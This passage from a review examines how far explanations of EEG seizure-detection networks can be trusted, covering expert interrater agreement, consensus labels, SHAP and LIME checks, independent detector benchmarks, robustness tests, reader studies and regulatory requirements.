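The largest estimate for intensive-care patterns comes from *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Thirty experts from 18 institutions sorted ten-second segments into the six classes that ProtoPMed-EEG also uses. For discharges between seizures, eight experts voted yes or no on candidate waveforms in *Interrater Reliability of Experts in Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges in Electroencephalograms* (Jing, Herlopian and colleagues, 2020). The
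candidates were mixed with 660 control waveforms from discharge-free EEGs. The raw agreement for newborns below is calculated from the vote counts that Kljajic and colleagues report.

| Source | What the experts judged | Experts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues, 2023 | Six classes of pattern, 50,697 segments | 30 | 52% | 0.42 |
| Jing and colleagues, 2020 | 13,262 single waveforms | 8 | 72% | 0.49 |
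| Jing and colleagues, 2020 | Any discharge in the whole EEG, 1,051 EEGs | 8 | 81% | 0.69 |
| Kljajic and colleagues, Helsinki data | Seizure or not at each moment, 79 newborns | 3 | 94% | 0.77 |
| Kljajic and colleagues, Cork data | Seizure or not at each moment, 51 newborns | 3 | 99% | 0.80 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks and the formulas for chance agreement differ. Even a kappa of 0.77 leaves a lot of disagreement about which samples contain seizures. In the Helsinki data, at least one expert marked a seizure in 18.4% of the samples, but all three did so in only 9.8%, just over half as many.

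Agreement is lower still in doubtful cases. *Pitfalls in EEG Analysis in Patients With Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus* found a kappa of 0.53 for the presence of seizure activity in patients who had the condition, and about zero in those whose doctors only suspected it. *Characteristics of electroencephalographic changes after hemispheric disconnection surgery* found a higher kappa, 0.89, for the presence of discharges, but with only two readers and 16 patients.

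An explanation often names a feature more specific than a seizure, and experts can find such features hard to identify. In an early test of the critical-care terminology, agreement on evolution, which is central to the definition of a seizure, had a kappa of only 0.21. Tesh, Zahoor and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Rater Reliability of EEG-Based Encephalopathy Grading*, asked nine experts to look for 29 features in 32 short EEG samples and compared their answers with a consensus of the three experts who had designed the test. The nine found generalised periodic discharges without a triphasic shape 65% of the time and background beta activity only 42%. Some confused beta activity with muscle artefact.

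Much of the disagreement seems to come from experts using different thresholds. In the 2020 study, Jing and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all eight experts, using ten waveform features and a separate threshold for each expert. The model reproduced a typical expert's votes with 80% accuracy, and fitting a separate model to each expert did no better. Jing and colleagues reached the same conclusion about intensive-care patterns in their 2023 study.

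It makes more sense to compare a graded explanation with the share of experts who call a wave a discharge than with a single yes or no. Suppose three experts require a sharpness of at least 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively before they call a wave a discharge. A wave at 0.6 gets two votes out of three, and an explanation that puts its sharpness at 0.6 is consistent with all three experts' votes.

### The ceiling

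Disagreement limits how well even a perfect explanation can score. Let two experts each be right 80% of the time on a yes/no question, such as whether a seizure involves the left temporal region, and let their errors be independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If two experts each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of cases. When yes and no are equally common, that gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36. An explanation that is always right will match either expert only 80% of the time. One that matches an expert 90% of the time must be repeating some of her mistakes, which can easily happen if she also labelled the examples used to build it.

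A majority of three such experts is right more often:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

so a perfect explanation would match the majority about 90% of the time. One can also run the first calculation backwards. The 72.4% agreement on single waveforms is what two experts would reach if each were right about 83% of the time.

High agreement between two experts does not establish that a label is true, because their errors are probably not independent. Experts learn from the same textbooks, and both may misread the same borderline wave. If each expert were right 80% of the time and they always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every label, but 20% of the labels would be wrong.

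A single expert's readings also vary. In *Intra Rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts*, 13 experts read the same EEGs twice. They agreed with their own earlier answers 90% of the time on epileptiform abnormalities and 82% of the time on other abnormalities.

### Which experts form the consensus

Developers usually combine several experts' labels into one. *Moving the field forward*, a review of deep learning for epileptiform abnormalities, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires three EEG readers for an algorithm's approval; the choice of those readers matters a great deal.

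In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) studied 604 recordings from a portable headband with ten electrodes. Several of these researchers work for Ceribell, which makes the headband and the algorithm they tested. Five experts read every recording to judge whether it showed electrographic status epilepticus, which means roughly ten minutes of continuous seizure activity or seizures for at least 20% of an hour. Two more experts read 382 of the recordings.

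In the study by Alsherbini and colleagues, a majority of the five experts identified eight cases of status epilepticus. When only three of the five were counted, the majority identified between 4 and 18 cases, depending on which three were chosen. Leaving out the one reviewer who diagnosed the condition most readily reduced the eight cases to three. The algorithm's output stayed the same, but its sensitivity was 87.5% against the full group and had a median of 71.4% against the groups of three. Whether an explanation that uses the term "status epilepticus" is judged correct would depend just as arbitrarily on the choice of experts.

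The usual ways of forming a consensus each have a drawback. If developers keep only the samples on which all experts agree, they discard the difficult ones, and they discard more with every expert they add. A majority vote keeps every sample but gives the same label whether the experts split six to four or agree unanimously. Joint review, in which experts discuss their differences, takes a lot of time and can favour the most forceful expert.

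Kljajic and colleagues recommend supplementing the usual scores with a test that needs no consensus. Their expert-equivalence test for neonatal seizure detectors puts the detector in an expert's chair and measures whether the group agrees less than before:

1. Compute kappa among the experts on many random resamples of the data. The margin m is the distance from the mean down to the 2.5th percentile.
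2. Replace each expert in turn with the detector, recompute kappa and average the changes.
3. Pass the detector if the 5th percentile of the average change is above −m.

A simulation with known correct answers compared this test with its rivals on groups of 30 raters, some accurate and some not. The test's weighted accuracy in separating the accurate raters from the others was 0.964 to 0.993. A lenient version, which requires the detector to perform comparably to only one expert, scored about 0.66, no better than passing every rater.

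They then applied several tests to a detector from 2019, using the Helsinki annotations. The detector failed one test because the 5th percentile of its average change was −0.176, below the limit of −0.077. It passed another, which compares the experts' agreement among themselves with the detector's agreement with their majority. An earlier study, using a different criterion, had declared the detector non-inferior to experts.

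The simulation treats each moment as independent, but real disagreements cluster at the edges of seizures and in ambiguous patterns. Robert Hogan, who co-wrote the paper, also led the study that introduced the original version of the winning test, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be welcome.

Researchers could test a saliency map against neurologists' judgment using only annotations. Three neurologists would mark the channels that each seizure involves, and software would convert the map into the same yes/no marks. If replacing one neurologist's marks with the map's barely lowered kappa, a measure of agreement, the map would be about as good as another expert's opinion, though it could still reflect an error that all the experts share.

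### SHAP and LIME against measured features

Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues measured features instead of relying on expert opinion about them. They trained a separate convolutional network for each patient on two-second windows, using 24 cases from CHB-MIT, 10 from Siena and 21 from TUSZ. On test sets with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows, the best average accuracies were 0.84 for CHB-MIT, 0.73 for Siena and 0.64 for TUSZ.

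For seizure windows that the network had classified correctly, SHAP and LIME gave each channel one importance score. Fourteen features of each channel, such as standard deviation, peak frequency and sample entropy, were also computed for the full signal and for three frequency bands, which makes 56 values per channel. Spearman's rank correlation was then calculated for each patient and feature. It is high if channels with higher values of the feature also tend to have higher importance scores.

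Most of the correlations were close to zero, even where the network was accurate. Only five patients had a correlation of 0.5 or higher. The highest was 0.71, for the standard deviation of the beta band in a patient whose network was 96% accurate. In all five patients, the strongest correlations were with measures of the signal's size or spread. This fits the earlier evidence that seizure networks respond to amplitude, but it is weak support, because the networks for two of the five patients were right only 54% and 63% of the time.

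Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues conclude that importance scores may not correspond to EEG features even when a network performs well. They acknowledge that their correlation detects only steadily rising or falling relationships, and that they used few features. None of the features measures evolution or spread from one channel to another.

The study also computed one correlation coefficient per patient and feature across the patient's windows, which may have hidden a relationship between the features and their SHAP scores. SHAP scores in a window add up to the difference between the network's output and its baseline, which cannot exceed 1. If every channel doubles in amplitude from one window to the next, the amplitude features double, but the scores can hardly rise. A network that relied entirely on amplitude could therefore produce a weak correlation. Correlating across channels within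 each window would have avoided this problem.

### When the labellers are also the judges

Unlike measured features, concept labels depend on who assigns them. Expert opinion can enter at three stages: when experts label the seizures used to train the detector, when they label the examples of periodic discharges or beta activity that define a probe, concept direction or prototype, and when they judge whether the explanation is right.

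An error shared by all the experts will go unnoticed at every stage. Suppose experts label 100 windows as beta activity, but 20 of them contain only muscle artefact, a confusion that Tesh and colleagues observed. A probe that learns these labels perfectly will classify all 100 windows as beta activity. Its accuracy will be 100% when measured against the expert labels, but 80% when measured against what the windows actually contain. If most of the detector's false alarms come from the 20 muscle windows, the explanation will attribute them to beta activity, the experts will agree, and nobody will discover that muscle artefact is the cause.

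Having new experts judge the explanations corrects for one person's habits, but not for a mistake that the whole profession makes. It also hinders discovery, because experts will count an explanation as wrong if it describes a real but unfamiliar sign.

Defining concepts by measurement wherever possible is part of the remedy. Software can count discharges per second, and an electrode over the jaw muscle can record when a patient chews. Evolution is harder to measure, but its definition is precise enough for researchers to try.

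### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If a neurologist marks a seizure at T7, on the left, but the saliency map for the alarm highlights T8, on the right, comparing the two does not show why they disagree. The model may be relying on an artefact at T8, or the explanation may be wrong about what the model uses. The label may be wrong, because the seizure is really on the right, or there may be a real sign at T8 that experts have not learned to recognise.

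Three further observations would usually distinguish them: whether the alarm stops when researchers remove the signal at T8, whether electrodes inside the skull on the right side record a seizure, and whether experts can see it when they reread the scalp EEG.

| Without the T8 signal | Right intracranial electrodes | Experts' second reading | Likely cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm continues | Not needed | Not needed | Faulty explanation |
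| Alarm stops | No seizure | Not needed | Faulty model |
| Alarm stops | Seizure | They see it | Faulty label |
| Alarm stops | Seizure | They see nothing | Real sign that experts miss |

These inferences can fail. The alarm may continue because the network gets the same evidence from another channel, and intracranial electrodes may miss a seizure a few centimetres away. The second reading should also be blind, with T8 traces from other patients mixed in, because an expert who has seen the map may convince herself that the sign is there.

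Planted signals make the label certain. Researchers can take a seizure-free EEG, b, and add a known signal, s, such as a rhythm at T7 that slows from 5 to 3 Hz, or chewing artefact from a volunteer. The effect of the addition on the network's output is exactly

G(b + s) − G(b)

so they can check whether the explanation names the right signal and gives it about the right weight. Avramidis and colleagues measured effects of this kind when they inserted artificial waveforms into the Siena recordings. The next step is to test whether an explanation reports them.

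Researchers can also plant a shortcut before training, for example by adding a faint 17 Hz tone to one electrode in most of the seizure windows and few of the others. If they confirm that the trained network's alarms follow the tone, they know that any explanation attributing those alarms to epileptiform discharges is wrong, even if a neurologist finds it convincing.

Drugs that paralyse the muscles offer independent evidence about real muscle artefact. In *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity*, four epileptologists read EEGs from critically ill patients. Their kappa for epileptiform discharges was 0.10 at first, 0.26 after software reduced the artefact, and 0.51 after paralysis. Their sensitivity for convincing discharges rose from 41% to 72% with paralysis.

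The same kind of recording could test a detector. If its alarms stop after the patient is paralysed but the discharges continue, muscle artefact was probably causing the alarms, and an explanation that attributed them to the discharges was unfaithful. Doctors cannot paralyse patients just to test a detector, but some patients on ventilators receive paralysing drugs anyway.

To look for signs that experts miss, researchers would need patients with scalp and intracranial electrodes at the same time. They would collect the alarms that scalp readers had rejected as false and count how many coincided with an intracranial seizure. If seizures took up 1% of the recording, about one rejected alarm in 100 would coincide by chance. If 20 in 100 did, the network would be detecting seizure activity that the readers had overlooked. Researchers could then remove the pattern named in the explanation from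 the scalp EEG, see whether those 20 alarms stopped, and look for the same pattern in new patients.

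## The case for tested performance, and what studies of clinicians show

A hospital could decide whether to trust a seizure detector without any explanation of how it works. It would run the detector on patients and wards that were not in its training data, count the missed seizures and false alarms, and buy it if both were low enough. Doctors already judge many medicines this way. They prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain, because there was good evidence that it does.

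Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known argument for this position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions. A heat map marks a region but doesn't show what mattered within it, so clinicians tend to assume it was the sign they would have looked for themselves. They recommend relying on thorough validation and keeping explanations for developers and auditors who study a model's overall behaviour.

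This argument is even stronger for seizure detection because a missed seizure raises no alarm, which leaves nothing to explain. Only a performance test will reveal the miss. Even a faithful explanation doesn't show how often the detector is right. A neurologist who knows that the network responded to periodic discharges at 2 Hz still needs to know what share of such alarms turn out to be seizures.

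There are three good replies. First, Barnett and Rudin's group would object that the criticism applies to explanations added after training, whereas a prototype network shows the comparison it used (though not how its earlier layers arrived at it). Second, good average performance doesn't show whether a particular alarm is right. If 30% of a detector's alarms are right, someone still has to work out which ones, and an explanation might help. Third, a test measures performance only under the conditions it includes. A detector that relies on muscle artefact may do well in a unit where most seizures are convulsive, then fail in intensive care, where many patients hardly move.

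Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for auditing, so the dispute is mostly about their use at the bedside. How much a hospital can rely on performance alone depends on how well that performance was tested.

### Scoring seizures instead of windows

In *Effiformer*, Aadi, Sukhija and colleagues (2026) report an average accuracy of 99.3% and a sensitivity of 99.8% on CHB-MIT. They divided each child's 30-second windows into training, validation and test sets, so the network had trained on data from every child in the test set. Only 357 of the 111,948 windows contained a seizure. A program that always answered "no seizure" would therefore have a higher accuracy than the network, about 99.7%, but a sensitivity of zero.

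Scores like these do not answer a clinician's questions, which are how many seizures the patient had, how many the software missed and how many false alarms it raised. *SzCORE* (2024), a shared framework for testing detectors, therefore recommends scoring whole seizures as well as individual samples. Its default rules are generous:

- any overlap between an alarm and a seizure counts as a detection, however short;
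- an alarm up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it still counts;
- the software merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits events longer than five minutes.

Suppose a patient has five seizures, and the detector finds three and raises nine false alarms. Its sensitivity is 3/5 = 0.6, and its precision is 3/12 = 0.25. The usual summary is the F1-score, the harmonic mean of the two:

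F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 + 0.25) = 0.35

The F1 formula doesn't include seizure-free time, because this kind of scoring has no true negatives. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) notes that a model that never detects a seizure gets an F1 of zero.

### Twenty-eight detectors on new patients

Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025) report the largest independent test of this kind in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*. They invited developers to submit trained detectors as sealed software packages and ran 28 of them on recordings that no developer had access to. The recordings contain 398 seizures in 4,360 hours of EEG from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

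The table shows five of the 28 results, averaged over patients.

| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeizureTransformer | 37% | 29% | 32% | 1 |
| Van Gogh Detect | 39% | 25% | 30% | 3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 30% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 60% | 15% | 24% | 13 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 2% | 290 |

The winner missed nearly two-thirds of the seizures. Almost all the developers had reported much higher scores on data they had chosen themselves. The abstract suggests that the best detector outperformed both commercial systems and earlier challenge entries, but Dan and colleagues also cite an F1 of 44.1% for a commercial product, Encevis 1.7. That figure comes from different recordings and slightly more lenient scoring, so neither claim is secure.

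Average scores are less useful to a clinician than the spread across patients. All five leading detectors scored zero in 15 of the 65 patients. HySEIZa v1 had a lower average than SeizureTransformer but ranked better from patient to patient, although the difference was not statistically significant. The seizures that most detectors missed had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for the easy ones. Dan and colleagues think the 15 patients had EEG patterns that no submission captured, but they don't identify those patterns. A hospital that knows only the averages cannot tell whether its next patient will be like those 15.

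For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors made the same mistake. Dan and colleagues take this as a sign that false alarms come mainly from the quirks of each algorithm and not from artefacts that would fool any detector. However, judging by their published daily rates, the six least selective detectors produced about three-quarters of all the false alarms, so agreement among the more selective ones could be much higher. This would be worth checking, because a hospital could deal with a shared cause, such as chewing, once for every product.

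Errors in the labels also make performance tests less accurate. *LookAroundNet* (2026) examined its detector's individual false alarms in one dataset and found that some were real seizures the labellers had missed. A few recordings with loose electrodes or other artefacts produced a disproportionate share of the rest. Neither problem was visible in the summary scores.

The scoring has a similar weakness. If a network responds to jaw-muscle activity during a convulsion, its alarm overlaps the seizure and counts as correct. This shortcut lowers the network's score only if the test also includes chewing without a seizure or seizures without muscle activity.

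### Damaging the recordings on purpose

Testers can create difficult recordings by altering ordinary EEG. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) add noise, remove electrodes, change filters or lower the sampling rate, then count the seizures that a detector still finds. They demonstrate this with SeizureTransformer, the winner of the Danish challenge, on the evaluation part of the Temple University seizure corpus.

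| Condition | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57% | 69% | 16.7 |
| Random noise as strong as the signal | 36% | 94% | 1.5 |
| Four filter settings | 57% | 69% | 16.7 |
| Lower sampling rates | 57–60% | 62–69% | 16.7–24.1 |
| Two electrodes set to zero (O1 and O2, or T7 and T8) | 0% | – | 0 |

Heavy noise made the detector raise fewer alarms and miss 64% of the seizures instead of 43%. A nurse would notice fewer alarms and might think the detector was working better. No explanation of an alarm could have revealed the increase in missed seizures.

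The last row may not describe the network itself, though it would be a serious concern if it did, because electrodes often come loose. Mohammadi and Zarei caution that, for models that require a fixed set of channels, extreme electrode loss can be more a test of configuration than of robustness. Their figures support this. On a subset of ten patients, they ran the network five times with random units switched off and recorded the share of runs that labelled each sample a seizure. With electrodes removed, the average share stayed close to its usual 3%. It should have fallen towards zero if the network had stopped responding, so the surrounding software may have discarded the output.

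The same five runs can also be used to check whether a measure of the network's confidence could substitute for an explanation. A clinician could ignore uncertain outputs if the runs disagreed whenever the detector was wrong. On unaltered EEG, an average of 76% of runs classified false-alarm samples as seizure, and only 4% did so for samples from missed seizures. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a sample must score high to become a false alarm. Even so, disagreement between runs gave little warning of the missed seizures.

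Mohammadi and Zarei also made tiny changes calculated to mislead the network, and some raised false alarms to more than 240 a day. Oddly, the changes meant to push the output away from "seizure" did this most consistently, so the labels may be reversed. Accidental noise in a hospital is very unlikely to match such changes, and the attack's strength has no calibrated equivalent in microvolts.

They argue that artificial damage reproduces what happens when a detector moves to a new site, and that a separate test on another collection is therefore unnecessary. The results for SeizureTransformer suggest otherwise. Its precision was 69% on the Temple recordings and 29% in Denmark, and one reason is simply how often seizures occur. The Danish patients had 398 seizures in 4,360 hours, or about 2.2 a day. A detector with the Temple figures for sensitivity and false alarms would find 0.57 × 2.2 =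 1.25 of them a day, and its precision would be

1.25 / (1.25 + 16.7) = 7%

No test with added noise would have predicted that. A hospital needs to know the detector's precision on its own patients, or at least on patients who have seizures about as often as they do.

### What explanations did for seizure predictors

Performance can be enough to decide whether to use a detector, but explanations can still serve other purposes. In *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023) tried to identify those purposes by asking potential users.

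They worked on predicting seizures rather than detecting them. A neurologist can check a detector's explanation against the seizure she sees in the EEG, but nobody knows what the EEG should look like half an hour earlier, so she has nothing comparable to check a predictor's explanation against.

Pinto and colleagues built three models for each of 40 people with drug-resistant temporal lobe epilepsy, using recordings made before possible surgery. From easiest to hardest to inspect, the models were a logistic regression, a group of support vector machines (classifiers that draw a boundary between two sets of examples) and neural networks. They trained each model on the patient's first three seizures and tested it on the later ones, 104 in all. Each model classified five-second windows as ordinary or as belonging to the 30 to 60 minutes before a seizure.

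| Model | Average share of seizures predicted | False alarms an hour | Patients predicted better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13% | 0.40 | 5 of 40 |
| 15 support vector machines | 17% | 0.87 | 7 of 40 |
| 3 convolutional networks | 4% | 0.18 | 3 of 40 |

They then chose patients for whom the models had worked well or badly and prepared explanations. These included SHAP scores for each feature, plots of how the output changed with a feature, and graphs of the estimated risk over hours. For the neural networks, they used LIME to mark the stretches of EEG that had contributed to a warning. Pinto and colleagues interviewed ten data scientists, revised the material, and then interviewed ten clinicians, both neurologists and EEG technicians. They analysed the transcripts with grounded theory, which draws themes from what people say instead of testing a preset hypothesis.

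The graphs of risk over time were the easiest to understand and raised the most questions. Several false alarms, for instance, came at similar times on successive days, which suggested a daily cycle. The choice of electrodes mattered less than expected, because a distant electrode could be either a mistake or part of a wider epileptic network. Clinicians found no pattern in the EEG that LIME had marked. None objected that the support vector machines or neural networks were opaque. Statements of the form "if this feature had been lower, there would have been no alarm" did not help, because a patient can't lower a feature of her brain activity.

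Pinto and colleagues use one patient's model to show how they think explanations should work. Five of its seven features measured gamma activity (above 30 Hz), which made the clinicians suspicious because scalp electrodes record gamma poorly and muscles produce a lot of it. The patient's muscles might have jerked before a seizure. The team retrained the model on one simple measure at a time, such as delta power or overall variance. All these versions behaved similarly for one of the two test seizures. They differed for the other, but the outputs of several still rose in a similar way. The team concluded that the whole EEG background had changed and rejected the muscle explanation.

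That conclusion seems too quick. Jerks also move electrodes and cables, which adds power at low frequencies, so similar results across bands are roughly what movement would produce. Video might have settled the question, but they had none. The approach is still good, because the explanation led to a testable suspicion.

Pinto and colleagues conclude from such cases that the purpose of explaining a predictor is to improve it, not to justify its decisions. They think researchers should use explanations to form hypotheses, try to refute them, and trust the model more if it survives these tests. This fits with Ghassemi and colleagues' view that explanations belong in auditing.

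The findings from Pinto and colleagues' interviews with clinicians about seizure prediction apply only partly to seizure detection. The clinicians could not judge the marked EEG because nobody can recognise the state before a seizure, whereas a detector's explanation points to something they are trained to read. The prediction models also worked for so few patients that there was often little real knowledge to explain. Pinto and colleagues criticise earlier work for not evaluating whether explanations help specialists complete their tasks, but their own interviews did not measure this either, since they recorded opinions and understanding.

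### Three studies of readers

The most direct evidence for EEG comes from the reader study of the prototype network ProtoPMed-EEG. Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people, and the eight who completed the study included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert, meaning a physician who had completed a fellowship in clinical neurophysiology.

Each participant classified the same 100 EEG samples twice, two weeks apart, as one of the five seizure-related patterns, "other" or "no idea". One randomly chosen group had the network's help in the first session and the rest had it in the second, so practice alone should not make the network's help look better. The team picked samples on which the experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each of the five patterns and "other".

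Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight participants improved. If the aid had made no difference, the chance of all eight improving would be less than 1 in 250, so the effect is very probably real. Participants took 32 seconds per sample with the aid and 25 without it. Agreement between pairs of participants also rose, from 47% to 62%, but copying the same answers from the screen would also have raised it.

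A gain of 24 points is large, but the test conditions favoured the network. The samples were mostly clear cases, which a network is most likely to get right, so following its advice was a good strategy. Few were borderline patterns, for which a second opinion would be most welcome. Seizures made up a sixth of the samples but are far rarer on a ward. Experts might also gain much less than people who start at 47%.

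Tang and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether specialists prefer ProtoEEG-kNN's matches to those from other methods. Four neurologists and one EEG fellow ranked four possible matches for each of 100 samples with clear discharges between seizures, without knowing where the matches came from. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first 47.4% of the time. Deep kNN, a more standard way of finding neighbours in a network's representation, came first 37.0% of the time. Random ranking would put each method first 25% of the time.

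The examples therefore look more alike to experts, which is evidence of plausibility. Nobody in the study had to make a diagnosis, so the results do not show that better matches lead to better decisions. Tang and colleagues also used only samples in which at least six of eight specialists had seen a discharge, and ambiguous waves may be much harder to match.

In a study of saliency explanations, Raab and colleagues asked users to assess XAI4EEG's outputs under time pressure, as often happens in clinics. Users validated outputs substantially faster with the XAI4EEG display than with a selection of ordinary SHAP plots, and their trust and confidence were also higher.

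Measures of speed and trust are hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy. A user might work faster with a clearer display because she spots mistakes sooner, or because she stops looking for them. Greater trust in correct outputs is an improvement, but it is dangerous if users also trust wrong outputs more.

No participant in these studies saw the output of a probe or a sparse autoencoder, so the studies did not test the sensible idea that a neurologist would make better decisions after reading "this alarm depends on muscle artefact" on the screen.

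### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Participants in the ProtoPMed-EEG study received the network's answer and its explanation together, so the study can't separate their effects on the 24-point improvement. The prototypes might have added to the benefit, done nothing or reduced it. Any comparison between such an aid and no aid has this problem. The XAI4EEG study kept the prediction the same and compared two displays, but this doesn't show whether either display is better than none.

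A study with three groups of readings can separate the effects:

1. The reader sees the EEG alone.
2. The reader sees the EEG and the network's output.
3. The reader sees the EEG, the output and the explanation.

The difference between the second condition and the first is the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the third and the second is the effect of the explanation. Each reader should see a given EEG only once, so that she can't remember an earlier answer, and the version she sees should be chosen at random.

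The EEGs must include enough cases that the network gets wrong, and the results for those cases should be reported separately. To see why, suppose the network is right on 80 of 100 EEGs, and consider two explanations.

| What the reader sees | Accuracy when the network is right | Accuracy when the network is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| EEG and output | 90% | 40% | 80% |
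| EEG, output and a persuasive explanation | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| EEG, output and an informative explanation | 90% | 60% | 84% |

A study that compared the persuasive explanation with no aid would report a gain of ten points, all of it from the network's output. The explanation adds nothing to overall accuracy, and it halves accuracy on the cases where the reader needed to overrule the network. The informative explanation gains only four points over the output alone, but it restores much of the accuracy that readers lost on those cases when they were shown the output.

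Wrong outputs are rare in a natural sample, so a study has to include extra ones and then weight the results to match realistic proportions. For seizure detectors, the wrong outputs should have known causes, such as chewing, a loose electrode or periodic discharges that experts judge not to be a seizure. The test should also include missed seizures, because explanations that accompany only alarms cannot help with those, and a reader used to good explanations might search the stretches without alarms less carefully.

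The study would also benefit from a fourth group that sees a sham explanation, such as a saliency map or set of matches taken from another patient's alarm. If readers did just as well with the sham, the benefit would not depend on what the explanation contained. Researchers can run a similar check on a saliency method by testing it on a network with random weights.

### When the model was deliberately biased

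A large trial outside neurology came close to this design. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They randomly assigned each clinician to see the model's predictions either alone or with heat maps over the X-ray.

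Some predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models marked parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
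| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 points |

The harm from biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from good ones, and the heat maps did little to reduce that harm. With a biased model, they made a difference of 2.3 points (before rounding), with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This result is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm, but it rules out the idea that showing a heat map is enough to make a biased model safe.

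This is the strongest evidence for putting performance first, because a test on the right patients would have found the bias that misled the clinicians. Comparing the model's results for patients over and under 80 would have been enough. The evidence also fits the concern that clinicians don't know how to interpret a heat map, even when it shows the model's bias.

Neurologists reading EEG might do better than the trial's participants, most of whom were general hospital clinicians and not radiologists. A neurologist who sees a heat map highlight the jaw muscles may recognise an artefact at once. A heat map is also only one kind of explanation, and a named feature would leave less to interpret. Both are reasons to run the same trial with seizure detectors, using a version of the network trained to rely on muscle artefact as the biased model.

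### What regulators ask for

Barnett and colleagues cite new US and EU requirements and guidelines that call for interpretable medical AI, but the obligations for a seizure detector are fairly loose.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The exemption does not cover software that analyses signals from a recording device, such as EEG. A seizure detector is therefore a regulated device, even if prototypes or a saliency map explain its output well. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's performance, its limitations and, where available, the logic behind its output, but they do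 not prescribe a method.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard its output, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Medical devices that need outside certification count as high-risk if they contain AI or are AI software. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties will not apply to AI in regulated products, including these devices, until 2 August 2028.

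A manufacturer could plausibly meet the Act's wording with a saliency map, a page of similar EEGs, or a clear account of what an alarm means and how often it is wrong. The Act doesn't require evidence that clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than without it.
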